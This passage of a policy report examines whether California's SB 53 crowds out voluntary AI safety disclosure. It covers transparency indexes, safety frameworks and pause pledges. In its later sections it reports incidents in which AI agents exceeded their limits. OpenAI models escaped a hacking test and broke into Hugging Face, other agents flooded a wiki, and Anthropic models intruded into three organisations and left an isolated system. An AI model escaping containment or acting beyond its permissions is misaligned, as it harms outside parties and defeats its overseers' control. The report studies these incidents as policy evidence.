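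Even that smaller drop is partly due to changes in measurement. The researchers kept only nine questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones and revised the rest, often making them stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for describing its model's abilities in general terms, but now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Mistral alone lowered the nine companies' average by four points. Anyone could download its 2024 flagship model, but its 2025 flagship was closed. It also sent no report in 2025, so the researchers had to rely on what they could find.

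Some disclosures did disappear, though. OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and the energy it used in training. Meta still named the type of chip it used, but no longer said how many it used. Other disclosures became less detailed. In its system card for GPT-4, OpenAI had explained how it detected and punished misuse, but it said much less about this in the card for o3, its flagship in the 2025 index.

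These changes came before California's mandate, since the companies that submitted reports prepared them in May and June 2025, months before the governor signed SB 53. Many of the dropped items also concern data and computing, which the statute doesn't cover. Disclosure was probably already declining without the law, so blaming SB 53 for the whole difference between 2024 and 2026 would overstate its effect.

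The total score is a poor guide to safety disclosure, because only ten of the 100 questions deal directly with a model's risks and the safeguards built into it. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned seven of those ten points, Amazon five, Google three, Meta one and xAI none. OpenAI's total is low mostly because it discloses little about how it builds its models.

Only four of the 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested their models for risks before release and published the results with the model. Twelve published tests of what their models could do. Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to incentives, since good capability results help sell a model and risk results could lead to lawsuits. Among the largest developers, the safety disclosure that a mandate could crowd out was therefore concentrated at Anthropic and OpenAI.

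### Why the largest developers scored in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their scores ranged from 31 to 46, well below IBM and two smaller companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, but clearly above the bottom three. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. In their model, Bénabou and Tirole call these two incentives stigma and honour.

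This is plausible, but five scores can't establish it. The companies would have similar scores even if none of them cared about rankings, because they can afford staff to write detailed usage policies, which earn points, and they guard information about how they build their models, which loses points. Meta's score also fell by 29 points in a year, which would be surprising if it were trying to avoid ranking near the bottom.

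If the suggestion is right, the large developers want to disclose only a little more than the most secretive companies. A law that forces the most secretive companies to publish could push the large developers to disclose more. It could also reassure them that no company that complies will look bad, which would let them disclose less.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses seem to gain more from openness. The four such companies in the index averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has reason to ask about training data and safeguards. But Amazon, one of the four, scored only 39, and one company that declined to take part said this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on business customers.

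Users in general also don't seem to reward documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined models that anyone can download and found no meaningful relation between a model's popularity and the depth of its governance documentation. The identity of the developer mattered more. This suggests that a developer can neglect its model cards without losing users, though a few demanding customers might still reward good documentation.

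Companies also became less willing to take part in the index. The share of contacted companies that agreed to prepare a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. More companies would presumably have taken part if a high score had been worth much to them.

### Did the EU Code make its signatories more open?

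Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, counting xAI as a signatory, scored 11.2 points more on average than those that didn't. The Code is unlikely to have caused this, because it appeared only after the companies and researchers had prepared their reports, and the Commission could not yet enforce the underlying duties. Companies that were already open may also have been more willing to sign. Most of the gap came from scores on how people use models, including usage policies. Without IBM, the gap shrinks to about four points.

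Wan and colleagues likewise believe the Code had not affected the amount of transparency they measured. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, helped write the Code, so he had no obvious motive to play down its influence. They did find a sign that it had affected what companies write about. Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, which matches a risk the Code identifies.

### Late and missing safety reports

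Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, while advertising the model's lead on industry benchmarks. About two weeks later, Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported that this appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google called the release experimental but had already opened the model to free users.

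Google published the card on April 16, according to a timeline in *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI. It was six pages long and did not mention outside testing. Twelve days later, Google added that third parties had tested the model but did not name them. In August, Fortune (2025) reported on a letter in which British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public".

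Public criticism may have helped get Google to publish the model card and then add to it. But Google had said it would publish one eventually, and the card was short and came out when people were already using the model. SB 53 now requires at least a summary by the day of release. For a developer that would otherwise publish late, this requirement adds information and displaces very little voluntary disclosure.

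Other developers published even less. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) noted that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them. A mandate could crowd out little at these companies, because they voluntarily disclosed almost nothing about their models' safety.

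### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored all 16 on 30 yes-or-no tests based on the commitments, using public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored 13%. Every company reported on its models' capabilities, but 11 of the 16 offered no adequate public evidence that they were protecting their model weights from theft.

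The scores don't show how many promises the companies broke. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the others without telling anyone. Some points were also too easy to earn. For example, several companies passed the watermarking tests because they made no audio or images to watermark. The more robust finding is that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its commitments, because the White House hadn't set up a way to monitor compliance.

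Companies sometimes disclose more when asked. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their model weights, some for the first time because the researchers asked. Anthropic and Google were among the eight, although both cite security as a reason for withholding other details.

The next round of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). According to the law firm Freshfields, they would publish safety frameworks and details of their risk thresholds before a summit in France in early 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later.

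By December 2025, ten months after the French summit, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Six had not, including Mistral and all three Chinese companies. Of the other two, Samsung had published one only for AI that runs on its devices, and IBM had summarised its existing practices without publishing a framework for severe risks. IBM nevertheless had the best score in the index, so a high score on a general measure of transparency does not guarantee that a company has published such a framework.

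The pledge probably increased disclosure, because only a few companies had published frameworks before it. The developers most likely to fall under SB 53, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had all published frameworks by the time the law took effect, so for them it mostly made an existing practice compulsory.

The commitments in those frameworks were often modest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. The standard is demanding for such a young industry, as Stelling and colleagues accept. But a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was a matter of choice.

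Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" for important decisions, such as whether to pause development, and that some had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. A framework that is vague in 2026 may therefore have been vague before SB 53. Revisions made late in 2025 are harder to interpret, because the companies already knew what California would require.

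Outsiders also did not usually know whether companies followed their frameworks, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, had promised to commission outside reviews of their compliance. SB 53 could crowd out voluntary commitments like these, since it requires no audit.

### How AI developers differ from listed companies

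Most of the evidence on crowding out comes from stock markets, where thousands of companies report to investors who lose money if they misjudge the reports. AI developers disclose safety information under different conditions, some of which make crowding out less likely and others more likely.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two large developers that disclosed the most about safety, were private companies in December 2025, so withholding a test result could not lower a public share price. A big private investor can also ask for information that the public never sees. Amazon, Google and Meta have publicly traded shares, but their investors may not care much how a model performs on a test of biological weapons knowledge, because a disaster would mostly harm other people.

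In the disclosure models, some companies stop disclosing voluntarily because a mandate makes silence look less bad. The weak financial reward for transparency makes this less likely with AI, since the evidence on model cards suggests that most users never held silence against developers. But it also makes another kind of crowding out more likely. If profit doesn't explain why a company publishes its safety tests, it may do so because its researchers feel a duty to or because it wants to prevent regulation, and a new law can weaken both motives.

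Investors can compare a profit forecast with the actual profit within a year, but nobody can check a claim about catastrophic risk that way, because catastrophes are rare and a year without one proves little. Stricter audits seem to have made the forecasts of Arthur Andersen's former clients more believable. A compulsory safety summary can do less to make a developer's voluntary claims believable, so it is less likely to encourage voluntary disclosure.

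Disclosing technical details may also harm AI developers more than publishing a profit forecast harms a listed company. Google told the index's researchers that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its models, and that details of training data could help people poison the data. Anthropic cited competitive advantage and intellectual property on 27 of the 100 questions. Developers that expect more harm from disclosure voluntarily disclose less, which leaves less voluntary disclosure for a mandate to displace.

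In the earlier example, a rough mandatory label left outsiders worse informed only if more than about 37% of companies would have disclosed without it. In the 2025 index, 31% of all the companies and two of the five largest developers (40%) published risk results at release. Real disclosure is much more complicated than the example, so figures this close to the threshold don't indicate whether SB 53's summaries will leave outsiders better or worse informed.

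Companies can also cite security as a respectable reason to remove information they already wanted to remove. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a missing test result would have helped an attacker. Companies can therefore cut voluntary disclosure more easily, and researchers have more trouble detecting crowding out.

Suddenly ending disclosure is riskier when there are few developers, because people notice. Reporters wrote about Google's missing card within about two weeks, whereas one company among thousands can easily stop issuing forecasts unnoticed. But having few developers also makes imitation easier. Anthropic and OpenAI got the same result on 85 of the index's 100 questions. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Frontier Model Forum coordinates its members' disclosures, but developers could copy each other without coordination. If one shortened its system cards and nobody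 complained, its rivals would soon find out. Gradual dilution of disclosures therefore seems a greater danger than withdrawal.

Developers publish for several audiences that want different things. Stelling and colleagues cite research that companies often respond to public assessments, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. Developers can use SB 53's confidential summaries to reassure officials about internal use, so they have less need to publish that information and are more likely to move it from public reports to the summaries. Business customers want to know about training data, which SB 53 doesn't cover. Outside researchers want methods and full results, and a compulsory summary is a poor substitute for either. The law is therefore less likely to displace disclosures written for customers and researchers than those written to satisfy officials.

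## What have AI developers published beyond the minimum since January 2026?

Developers kept publishing optional safety information after SB 53 took effect. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish evidence about unreleased models, though the statute lets them keep that evidence private. But several developers had weakened their promises to stop work if their models became too dangerous, and xAI seems to have become less open.

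The table compares the main voluntary publications with California's legal minimum. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives to a deployed model. A behaviour specification explains how the company wants its models to act.

| Subject | What SB 53 makes large developers publish | What developers published or promised beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Managing severe risks | A safety framework on ten subjects | Anthropic: a separate voluntary policy and a roadmap of safety goals |
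| Risks of released models | A summary of assessments and results with each new model | Anthropic: regular reports on the overall danger from its models |
| Models used only inside the company | The company's general approach, in its framework | Anthropic: reports on some of these models. OpenAI: cases of misbehaviour in training and testing |
| Safety incidents | Nothing | OpenAI: 19 cases by October 16. Anthropic: its models' intrusions into three organisations |
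| Instructions to models | Nothing | Anthropic: system prompts and a behaviour specification. OpenAI: a behaviour specification. xAI: some system prompts |

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and its promise to pause

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on February 24, 2026. The company already had a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so this policy was voluntary. Williams and Freund analysed the changes for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

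Anthropic now promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly available models and any internal model that it thinks could add significantly to the danger. A Risk Report goes further than a system card because Anthropic also has to judge how dangerous its models are overall, estimate how much danger they add to the industry's total, and explain why it went ahead. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security and other safety work. Anthropic says it will report on its progress toward these goals but doesn't treat them as firm commitments.

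Williams and Freund observe that Risk Reports broadly resemble what SB 53 and the EU Code require developers to file with officials. A company that must prepare a confidential summary every three months has already done much of the work for a public report. If this encouraged Anthropic to publish, the Risk Reports are a case of crowding in. They are also the opposite of relocation, because Anthropic is telling the public what it could have told only officials.

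Easier preparation can't be the whole explanation. The other large developers have the same filing duties, but Williams and Freund found that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to filing for the new policy, arguing that a developer that slows down alone will fall behind, which could leave less responsible companies in the lead.

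Based on that argument, Anthropic dropped its earlier promise to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund think the new publications partly compensate for this, but a report doesn't commit the company to pausing. Readers of a Risk Report may learn that Anthropic considers a danger unacceptably high but released the model anyway. Under the old policy, they could have accused it of breaking its promise.

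The old promise may also have discouraged candour. Suppose a developer would gain some public trust by reporting that a model has crossed a danger threshold, but its own policy would then force a delay that hurts it far more than the trust helps. It has a strong incentive to conclude that the model falls just short of the threshold. Anthropic made this argument against its own old policy. Without the required delay, a company loses less by reporting honestly, so it can disclose more. The public may then know more about the danger but have less assurance that anyone will act on it.

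SB 53 is a poor explanation for the dropped promise. The law gives developers a reason to remove firm promises from an enforceable framework, but Anthropic had already put its enforceable commitments in another document. Its policy had also contained an escape clause for years. An earlier version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 makes that condition more prominent and starts from a lower level of safeguards.

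The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or voided pledges to pause, and that some had made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as the voluntary system eroding before governments had built a durable replacement. SB 53 does not require developers to pause, so it neither replaced these pledges nor prevented developers from weakening them.

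Anthropic did remove some optional information from its policy. The new version describes safeguards for only one capability level beyond current models, down from two. Anthropic had also promised that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable. It no longer promises this, although Williams and Freund think the Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

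The new policy also omits radiological and nuclear weapons and no longer mentions cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. All three appear in Anthropic's binding framework, so the company seems to have moved them from a voluntary document to an enforceable one. The public has lost nothing if the binding framework covers them in as much detail.

How much the Risk Reports add will depend on how candid Anthropic is. Anthropic decides what to redact, and an outside reviewer checks the redactions only if they are significant and the model meets a very high capability threshold. The promise to publish is voluntary, so Anthropic could drop it, as it dropped the promise to pause.

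### What OpenAI disclosed after the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools, announced on July 16, 2026 that an automated attacker had broken into its systems. The following week, OpenAI said its models had carried out the attack after escaping from a test of their hacking abilities.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this, because the law's narrow definition of an incident excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

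OpenAI's announcement therefore exceeded the legal minimum, but it wasn't wholly spontaneous, because Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion, stopped it and told the public. OpenAI still added important information by identifying its own test as the source. A day earlier, OpenAI had also disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment. That is a better example of voluntary transparency, because KQED doesn't report that outsiders already knew.

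OpenAI was less forthcoming about its agents' use of an old German wiki. On September 4, outside researchers reported that the agents had left about 17,000 posts there. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI replied that it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already disclosed.

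No existing rule clearly covered the wiki. OpenAI had signed the EU Code, but the Code's reporting deadlines apply to matters such as security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit any of those categories. Even under a stricter reading, OpenAI would have had to report the wiki only to officials.

On September 16 OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets rules for disclosing cases where a model acts in ways its developer did not intend or authorise. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and staff who think managers have wrongly suppressed one can appeal to senior leaders. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor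 investigation.

OpenAI puts complex cases, generally those involving outside parties, on a slower track. It may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it can delay details for legal or security reasons. The Hugging Face and wiki episodes both involved outsiders' websites, so the firmest deadlines probably would not have applied to either.

OpenAI published six reports on the first day, and its page listed 19 by October 16, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. OpenAI marked two of the last four as critical. The most recent case dated from October 6, so OpenAI found and published it within ten days.

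Most of the others took much longer. The majority dated from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. All four cases it added in mid-October had happened in June, and it didn't know about three of them until August or September. A deadline for publishing known cases can't make a company discover cases sooner, so better monitoring would probably have helped the public more here than a shorter deadline.

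The timing suggests that the researchers' report on the wiki prompted OpenAI's new framework more than SB 53 did. The framework appeared 12 days after the report, when SB 53 had been in force for more than eight months. Forlini (2026) notes in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that OpenAI had promised the framework in response to the wiki episode. OpenAI also admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal".

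This sequence fits the models in which outsiders aren't sure whether a silent company has bad news. Before July, few people outside OpenAI could have known that it had such incidents to report. After the Hugging Face and wiki episodes, its silence no longer suggested that it had none. SB 53 had not removed the earlier uncertainty, because incident reports filed under the law are confidential.

OpenAI may also have wanted to influence future rules. A member of its alignment team told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped the reports would inform shared standards and regulations. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that decisions about the pace of AI development need evidence that outsiders can examine (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). Both motives depend on rules that don't exist yet, so SB 53 would not have removed them.

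Legal risk didn't stop OpenAI from publishing more in September. The month before, 15 attorneys general had quoted its own account of the Hugging Face incident back to it, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating as well. OpenAI may have judged that investigators would find these cases anyway. If so, its example doesn't show what a company would do with incidents that nobody was looking for.

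The number of reports is also a bad measure of openness. Suppose a developer finds ten cases of misbehaviour one year and publishes five, then finds 50 the next year and publishes 20. Its reports have quadrupled, but the share of cases it publishes has dropped from 50% to 40%. OpenAI's framework is voluntary, so the company can withhold cases, and outsiders don't know how many it has found.

### Which other developers disclosed incidents?

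Anthropic said in July that its models had broken into three organisations during testing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (2026). An early version of its Mythos model had also left an isolated system when a researcher asked it to during a test, and had then gone further than asked.

When KQED published its report that month, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developers may each have had no such failure, missed one, or found one and not disclosed it. SB 53 gives the public no way to tell which.

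Most of the criticism and official attention went to OpenAI rather than to the developers that stayed silent. In the unraveling models, outsiders treat silence as bad news, which would have pressured the silent developers to explain themselves. Another developer could reasonably conclude from OpenAI's experience that it's better to say nothing. That would reduce voluntary disclosure, but the cause would be the public's reaction to an incident, not the statute.

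### Google, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The Future of Life Institute offers the broadest comparison of developers before and after SB 53 took effect. For its 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public documents and a survey, with evidence up to June 3. The same companies' grades in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, are a rough baseline. The table shows the three areas closest to safety disclosure.

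| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A− to B+ | B to C+ | C+ to B− |
| OpenAI | B to B− | B to C+ | C+ to C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C to B− | C+ to C+ | C+ to C |
| Meta | D− to D+ | D to D+ | D+ to C− |
| xAI | C to D | D to D− | D+ to D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D+ to D | D to F | F to D− |
| DeepSeek | C− to D− | D to F | F to F |
| Z.ai | C− to D | D+ to F | D− to D− |

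The information-sharing grades offer weak support for the fear that a legal minimum becomes a ceiling. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two most open companies, each slipped by a single step, while Google and Meta moved up. xAI doesn't fit the pattern, because it fell by a whole grade from an already mediocre one.

The grades also cover much more than disclosure. The ten indicators for information sharing include whether a company supports safety regulation, whether it signed the EU Code and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence. A company could lose marks for lobbying against a bill even if it published as much as before.

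Two features of the 2026 index could have affected the grades even if companies had changed nothing. Reviewers received a guide to the relevant provisions of SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws as a baseline, so they may have given less credit for things the law now required. The survey also included more detailed questions about financial and other ties between developers and their outside evaluators, which might have made external testing look less independent than before.

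Google improved partly by covering subjects that the law lists. Its updated safety framework addresses manipulation, misalignment and risks from Google's own use of its models, and much of the new material is part of the legal minimum under either SB 53 or the EU Code. Reviewers still couldn't tell who at Google could stop a release without the executives' agreement.

Meta was the clearest example of a developer improving from a low starting point. It published a framework with more detail on how it identifies threats, and reviewers found that it had carried out more internal and external evaluations. The law may have helped, but the Future of Life Institute also reports that Meta's attitude to the risks of advanced AI changed after a leadership reshuffle. The framework still didn't disclose its thresholds, and reviewers thought it narrowed the range of risks that counted.

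xAI provides the clearest case of withdrawal. It had answered the institute's survey for the previous edition but did not answer it in 2026. No law required those answers, so this was a voluntary disclosure that a covered company stopped making after January. Reviewers also found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. But SB 53 is not an obvious reason to ignore a survey, and SpaceX took over xAI in early 2026, which could have changed its priorities or its staff.

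The index omits Microsoft, which had published a safety framework before the law took effect, and Amazon. The institute chose companies mainly by how capable their models were and whether they had stayed at the frontier. The most useful comparison therefore excludes two of the richest developers, so the trend among the companies it covers may not hold for the industry.

### Did frameworks and system cards become vaguer?

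The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated more complete frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. But thresholds were rarely numerical, so readers often couldn't tell what test result would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute describes this as a weakness that persisted from earlier editions, so it is evidence that SB 53 failed to fix the vagueness, not that it caused it.

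More complete documents can also contain weaker promises. Reviewers noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, and its leaders to override its internal safety advisers. They criticised xAI for having no procedure linking its thresholds to its decisions about releasing a model. Both companies address how they make decisions, which satisfies at least the general wording of SB 53, but readers can't predict much from what either company wrote.

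OpenAI also published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026. Its headings use terms from the two main regimes, with "systemic risk" from the EU Code and "critical safety incident" from SB 53. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now has one document that seems written for regulators and another that predates the law. Promises could be moved from one to the other, so a reader would have to compare both documents to see whether each promise moved, changed or disappeared.

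The evidence on system cards is more limited. Reviewers in the index rated Google slightly behind Anthropic and OpenAI in the detail of its model cards, and found no data on automated AI research in xAI's evaluations. But they didn't compare each card with its predecessor item by item. A lower grade for risk assessment also doesn't necessarily mean a vaguer card, because the grade depends partly on which tests the company ran.

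Reviewers found that no company had run human uplift trials on its flagship model. These trials measure how much a model helps people do something harmful. If a new card doesn't include such a trial, the company may have stopped publishing the result or may not have run the trial, so the public can't distinguish crowding out through secrecy from crowding out through less testing.

The evidence so far suggests that developers have not moved public disclosures about models used only inside a company to SB 53's confidential channel. Anthropic promised to cover some internal models in its Risk Reports, and the first six cases in OpenAI's series all came from unreleased models or training runs. OpenAI also said in the institute's survey that outside testers had finished some of their work only after a period of broad internal use, an unflattering fact that the law did not require it to publish.

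This is good evidence that the confidential channel didn't stop all public disclosure. It can't show that developers held nothing back, because nobody outside the state government can compare their public accounts with their confidential filings.

### Why this record can't isolate the effect of SB 53

There are too few large developers for an average to show the law's effect. Among the five American companies in the index, the average grade for information sharing fell by 0.08 points on a four-point scale. Without xAI, it rose by 0.15, so the direction of the change depends on whether one company answered a survey.

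The models also became much more capable. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, according to the Future of Life Institute. A developer with more capable models may publish more because it has more incidents to report, or less because detailed results could help an attacker. Either change might have happened without SB 53.

In June, the federal government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #77* that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request. A developer facing this kind of intervention has to satisfy federal officials before it considers California's minimum. It might put its best evidence into private briefings, or publish more to show that a wider release is safe.

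Other deadlines were approaching in the EU, New York and Illinois. The threat of further regulation can keep voluntary disclosure high, so some of what developers published in 2026 may be a response to these rules or to the prospect of new ones.

Anthropic had another reason to reconsider what it published, because it filed to sell shares to the public in October. A company preparing a share offering has to describe its risks to investors, who can sue if it leaves out something important, but it also has a reason not to frighten them. These opposing pressures could have affected Anthropic's documents well before the filing.

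Developers may also have influenced one another. According to Constantin, OpenAI confirmed safety talks with Anthropic and Google days before it announced its reporting deadlines. An analyst told ABC News that the new system could encourage other developers to adopt similar practices. If they do, developers will report more at the same time, and each will appear to have responded separately to the law.

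### Comparisons that could tell us more

One approach is to compare developers the law covers with developers it doesn't. The index allows a crude version of this, with the three Chinese companies as the comparison group. Their average grade for information sharing fell from 1.57 to 0.90, while that of the five American companies fell from 2.28 to 2.20. The American average therefore fell by about 0.6 points less. Taken at face value, this would suggest that SB 53 and the other Western rules increased disclosure.

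The comparison with Chinese developers can mislead because they follow their own government's rules and the grades include subjects unrelated to disclosure. SB 53 may also cover some of them, since it doesn't explicitly exempt foreign companies. Alibaba easily exceeds the revenue threshold, so whether the law covers it depends on how much computing power it used to train its models and how far California's jurisdiction extends. Western developers just below the thresholds would make a better comparison group, although there may be very few of them at the frontier.

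A more promising approach is to compare different optional results within the same system card. Each card includes some on catastrophic risk, which are close to what SB 53 requires, and some on subjects such as bias, which are far from it. Tight schedules and strong competition should affect both kinds, but the law should mainly affect the results on catastrophic risk, because its required summaries and its ban on misleading statements concern that subject.

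Suppose covered developers published 30% fewer optional results on catastrophic risk and 10% fewer on other subjects, a gap of 20 percentage points. Some of that gap could reflect a growing fear of helping attackers, which matters more for weapons tests than for bias tests. If developers outside the law published 15% and 5% fewer, that fear would account for 10 points, and the remaining 10 would be the estimated crowding out.

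This calculation still assumes that the fear of helping attackers grew equally in both groups. It would also underestimate crowding out if the effect spread to developers the law doesn't cover, for instance because they copied the shorter cards.

To detect dilution, researchers would need to score the cards' wording as well as count the items. They could adapt the scale Frankel and colleagues used for profit forecasts and use scorers who don't know which card came first. Adding cards from 2024 and early 2025 would also show whether developers were already cutting back before SB 53, as the older transparency indexes suggest.

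The statute requires large developers to publish justifications for material changes to their frameworks, and these provide some useful evidence. Researchers could collect them and count how often developers say they removed a commitment because the law doesn't require it, because rivals have no equivalent, or because the old test stopped working. Companies may not give their real reasons, but a ban on misleading statements should discourage them from inventing false ones.

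The next legal deadlines, for New York's more detailed frameworks in 2027 and Illinois's audits in 2028, offer another test of crowding out. If developers expand the required parts of their documents around those dates while shortening the optional parts, the law will be a more plausible cause than it is for any change in 2026. Researchers should save the current versions now, because SB 53 does not require a company that withdraws an optional document to keep the old one online.

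## Which rules would keep disclosure above the legal minimum?

Besides raising or lowering the minimum, a legislature worried about crowding out can change what happens to a developer that publishes more than the law requires. For example, it can influence who can sue over the extra material, who checks it and who notices if it later disappears. Governments have hardly tried such rules on AI developers, so support for them comes mainly from theoretical models and evidence from other industries.

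### Protecting candid statements

Under SB 53, making an optional statement about catastrophic risk is legally riskier than staying silent, which encourages developers to withdraw such statements or make them vaguer. Other disclosure laws have the same problem. Under AB 2013, California's training data law, an honest account of a dataset could help a copyright owner sue the developer, while the penalty for leaving something out is at most $2,500 per violation. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a developer might rationally choose not to comply.

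A safe harbour for disclosures beyond the legal minimum would reduce legal risk only for developers that make them. In 1995, an American law created a safe harbour for profit forecasts, which then became more common in the industries that attracted the most lawsuits. An AI disclosure statute could bar the Attorney General from suing over an optional statement if the developer had evidence for it at the time and kept a dated copy of that evidence. Checking that record could settle a case sooner than applying SB 53's good-faith exception, which may depend on a long investigation.

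A developer can mislead readers even if it has evidence for everything it publishes. For example, it might run 20 tests of whether its model will deceive the people monitoring it, and publish only the four with reassuring results. The protection should therefore apply only if the developer also states how many such tests it ran and how many it left out.

Voluntarily disclosed bad news needs more legal protection than good news. When mandatory risk-factor disclosures gave American companies some legal cover, most of the forward-looking statements they added were optimistic. A legislature could avoid the same bias toward good news by barring plaintiffs from using a voluntarily published test result as proof that the developer knew about a danger. The rule would protect only unflattering results, because no one would cite a flattering one to prove that.

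The main objection to a safe harbour is that it takes evidence away from people harmed by a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. A narrow rule can preserve that liability by protecting the developer's statement but not its conduct. If a model helped someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital could still sue over the attack and use the developer's internal records to prove what it knew.

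California can protect developers only from liability under its own laws, and the 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI relied on other states' laws. Suppose that disclosure costs each company 10 in the earlier model, and that fear of lawsuits accounts for 6 of this, including 2 from Californian law. A complete Californian safe harbour would raise the share of companies that disclose from 80% to 84%. Protection from every such lawsuit would raise it to 92%, but would remove one of the reasons to believe what the companies write.

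### Requiring evidence instead of summaries

SB 53 lets a developer summarise its risk assessments, which could make its disclosures less informative. In the earlier example, a compulsory label that showed only whether a company's score was above 50 led some companies to stop publishing exact scores. A slightly more detailed label makes this problem worse. The table uses the same assumptions, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 and a disclosure cost of 10.

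| Grades on the compulsory label | Companies that publish their exact score | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 80% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 60% | 13.3 |
| 5 | 0% | 33.3 |
| 10 | 0% | 8.3 |
| 20 | 0% | 2.1 |

With five grades, the best company in each grade is only 10 points above the grade's average. Publishing its exact score would cost as much as it gained, so no company does. The label needs at least 12 grades to leave the public better informed than it would be without one, even though the mandate then crowds out all voluntary disclosure of the score.

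To get more detailed disclosure, a statute could require developers to publish the evidence itself, including the name of each test, the model's score, the score that would have triggered stronger safeguards, and a description of how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) suggests questions of this kind. For example, it asks what proportion of changes to a developer's training pipeline a human expert reviews, and the percentage given in answer is much harder to fudge than a description of the developer's "approach".

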